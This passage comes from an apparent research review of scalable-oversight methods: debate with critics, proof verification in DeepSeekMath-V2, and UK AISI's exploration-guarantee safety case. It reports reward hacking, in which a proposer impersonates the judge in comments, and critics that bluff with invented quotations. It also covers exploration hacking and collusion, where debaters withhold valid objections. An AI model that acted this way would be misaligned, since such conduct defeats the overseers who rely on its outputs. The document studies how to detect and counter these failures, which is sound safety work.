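The critic helped more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is a sign of reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task properly. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of responses by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak for much longer, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed about the same. This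 matters because, without known answers, a developer can't tell when to stop training.

Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped the critic from winning just by writing more, but it could still sway the judge in other ways. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. The reward favored any objection that might win votes, valid or not.

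In preliminary tests, a fixed critic performed about as well as the judge alone, or worse, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn along with the proposer. This fits the selection argument, because a fixed critic's blind spots stay the same while the proposer adapts to them. But the team also cites an experiment with best-of-N sampling in which optimizing the critic added little, so the evidence is mixed.

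To see what limited the critic, the team used the correct answers to train it on solutions from a fixed proposer. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. In either case, a larger search budget alone would not have solved the problem, because the critic could already detect many errors that it struggled to convince the judge of.

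Extra debate was more useful with a weaker judge. The team weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning in private and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer improved this judge's verdicts and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had no clear benefit. Critics facing the weak judge often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution.

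Training with a critic also took more compute. Only about half of each batch of training data taught the proposer to write solutions, and the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. The team did not vary how much private reasoning or search each side could use, so the results don't show what happens when one side has a larger budget. The experiment also didn't test obfuscated arguments, because the judge ruled only on the final answer.

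Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on an easier set of mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues note that this model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

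The proposer's accuracy can rise while the judge's verdicts get worse. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, J, the difference between those rates, is still 0.15. The proposer therefore learns to solve problems correctly, even though the judge rejects most of its correct solutions.

### Using search to label proofs

Extra compute can also produce training data. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model of the same name that writes and checks proofs. They first had mathematicians grade a sample of machine-written proofs. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to predict these scores.

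The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the team trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and made the verifier's reward depend on the result. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

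As the model's proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The team therefore replaced human grading with a search:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments. The analysis counts as valid if most of them agree with it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
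4. If no analysis reports a legitimate problem, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to human experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading completely. In quality checks, its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

The team also used heavy verification to solve hard problems. The model wrote 64 proofs of each statement and analyzed each proof 64 times. It then chose the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revised versions of each, each responding to a different analysis. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Each round therefore produced 512 revised proofs, which would require nearly 33,000 analyses if each was also analyzed 64 times. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out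 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts, rather than the verifier, graded the final proofs.

Treating "no flaw found" as "correct" is risky. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the flaw survives 64 independent checks about 4% of the time. It survives about 53% of the time if the chance is 1%, and about 94% if the chance is 0.1%.

The share of wrong labels also depends on how many proofs are correct to begin with. Suppose that detection chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that 1 in 65 flawed proofs survives 64 checks, and that every correct proof passes:

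| Proofs that are correct | Share of passing proofs that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 60% |

The same number of checks is therefore much less reassuring on problems that the model can rarely solve.

A wrong label also affects later training. It trains the verifier to give full marks to a proof with a hidden flaw, and the verifier then rewards the proof writer for similar proofs. More checks reduce the number of such labels, but the flaws that still get through are harder to find. Human experts can limit the damage by grading a random sample of the proofs that passed, though they may also miss a flaw that 64 checks missed. Shao and colleagues' good results come from competition mathematics, where nobody was trying to hide flaws from the verifier.

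### Whether extra search can rule out withheld refutations

A critic may fail to refute a false argument because it can't find the flaw or because it doesn't try. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses the second possibility in its sketch of a safety case based on debate. The institute assumes that training brings both debaters close to their best strategies, and it identifies exploration hacking as the main threat to this assumption. In exploration hacking, a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it.

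*Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes a version that involves both sides, in which several misaligned models could avoid raising valid objections to particular dangerous claims so that the debates on those claims would look like honest agreement.

UK AISI's sketch therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. One of its proposals is to draw many samples from a trusted model and keep the best. Suppose a weaker but trusted critic finds a refutation in 1,000 attempts, and the stronger critic in training never offers it. The developer then knows that the stronger critic has missed an available reward and can add the refutation to that critic's training data.

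A failed search proves much less. If 1,000 independent attempts by the trusted model find nothing, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.3%. But the critic in training may be far more capable and could be withholding a refutation the trusted model would almost never find. The sketch therefore treats this method as giving only a lower bound on how well a model should be able to explore.

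Another proposal is to keep the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward falls, the earlier training had not reached an equilibrium. A stable reward is some evidence that it had, but a critic that withheld refutations during the earlier training could keep withholding them. The sketch also proposes methods that examine a model's internal workings, and its authors expect to need new techniques of this kind. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee.

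Brown and colleagues tested how well training removes such behavior. They first taught a critic based on Llama 3.1 8B to accept false claims about health, using only questions that the original model could answer correctly. Its detection rate for lies about health fell from 56% to 8%. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts. With a perfect judge, its detection rate recovered to about 74% after 6,380 training steps and was still rising. A critic without the earlier training reached about 90%.

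Weaker judges slowed the recovery. They sometimes rewarded the critic for accepting a lie about health, although rejecting it was always the better strategy. A positive J was thus not enough to restore normal behavior within the available training.

In a second experiment, the team trained both debaters through self-play and instructed them to answer health questions wrongly. Accuracy on those questions recovered more slowly than on others, and adding rounds to each debate slowed it further. The judge often penalized the errors, so the debaters weren't hiding them well. The main cause seems to be that improvement on other topics no longer carried over to health questions, which made up only 14% of the training data. When the team raised that share to half, accuracy on health questions improved at the same rate as on the others.

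Kenton and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs, told the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the proposer's instructions, and the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without them. They call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might resist training more than one merely following a prompt. With a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors even though the proposer's accuracy recovered.

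Extra search can thus expose some withheld refutations, but it can't show that none remain. UK AISI's sketch adds that exploration is much more useful when developers can trust the reward. If the judge favors long critiques, for example, a critic that explores more may just learn to write longer ones.
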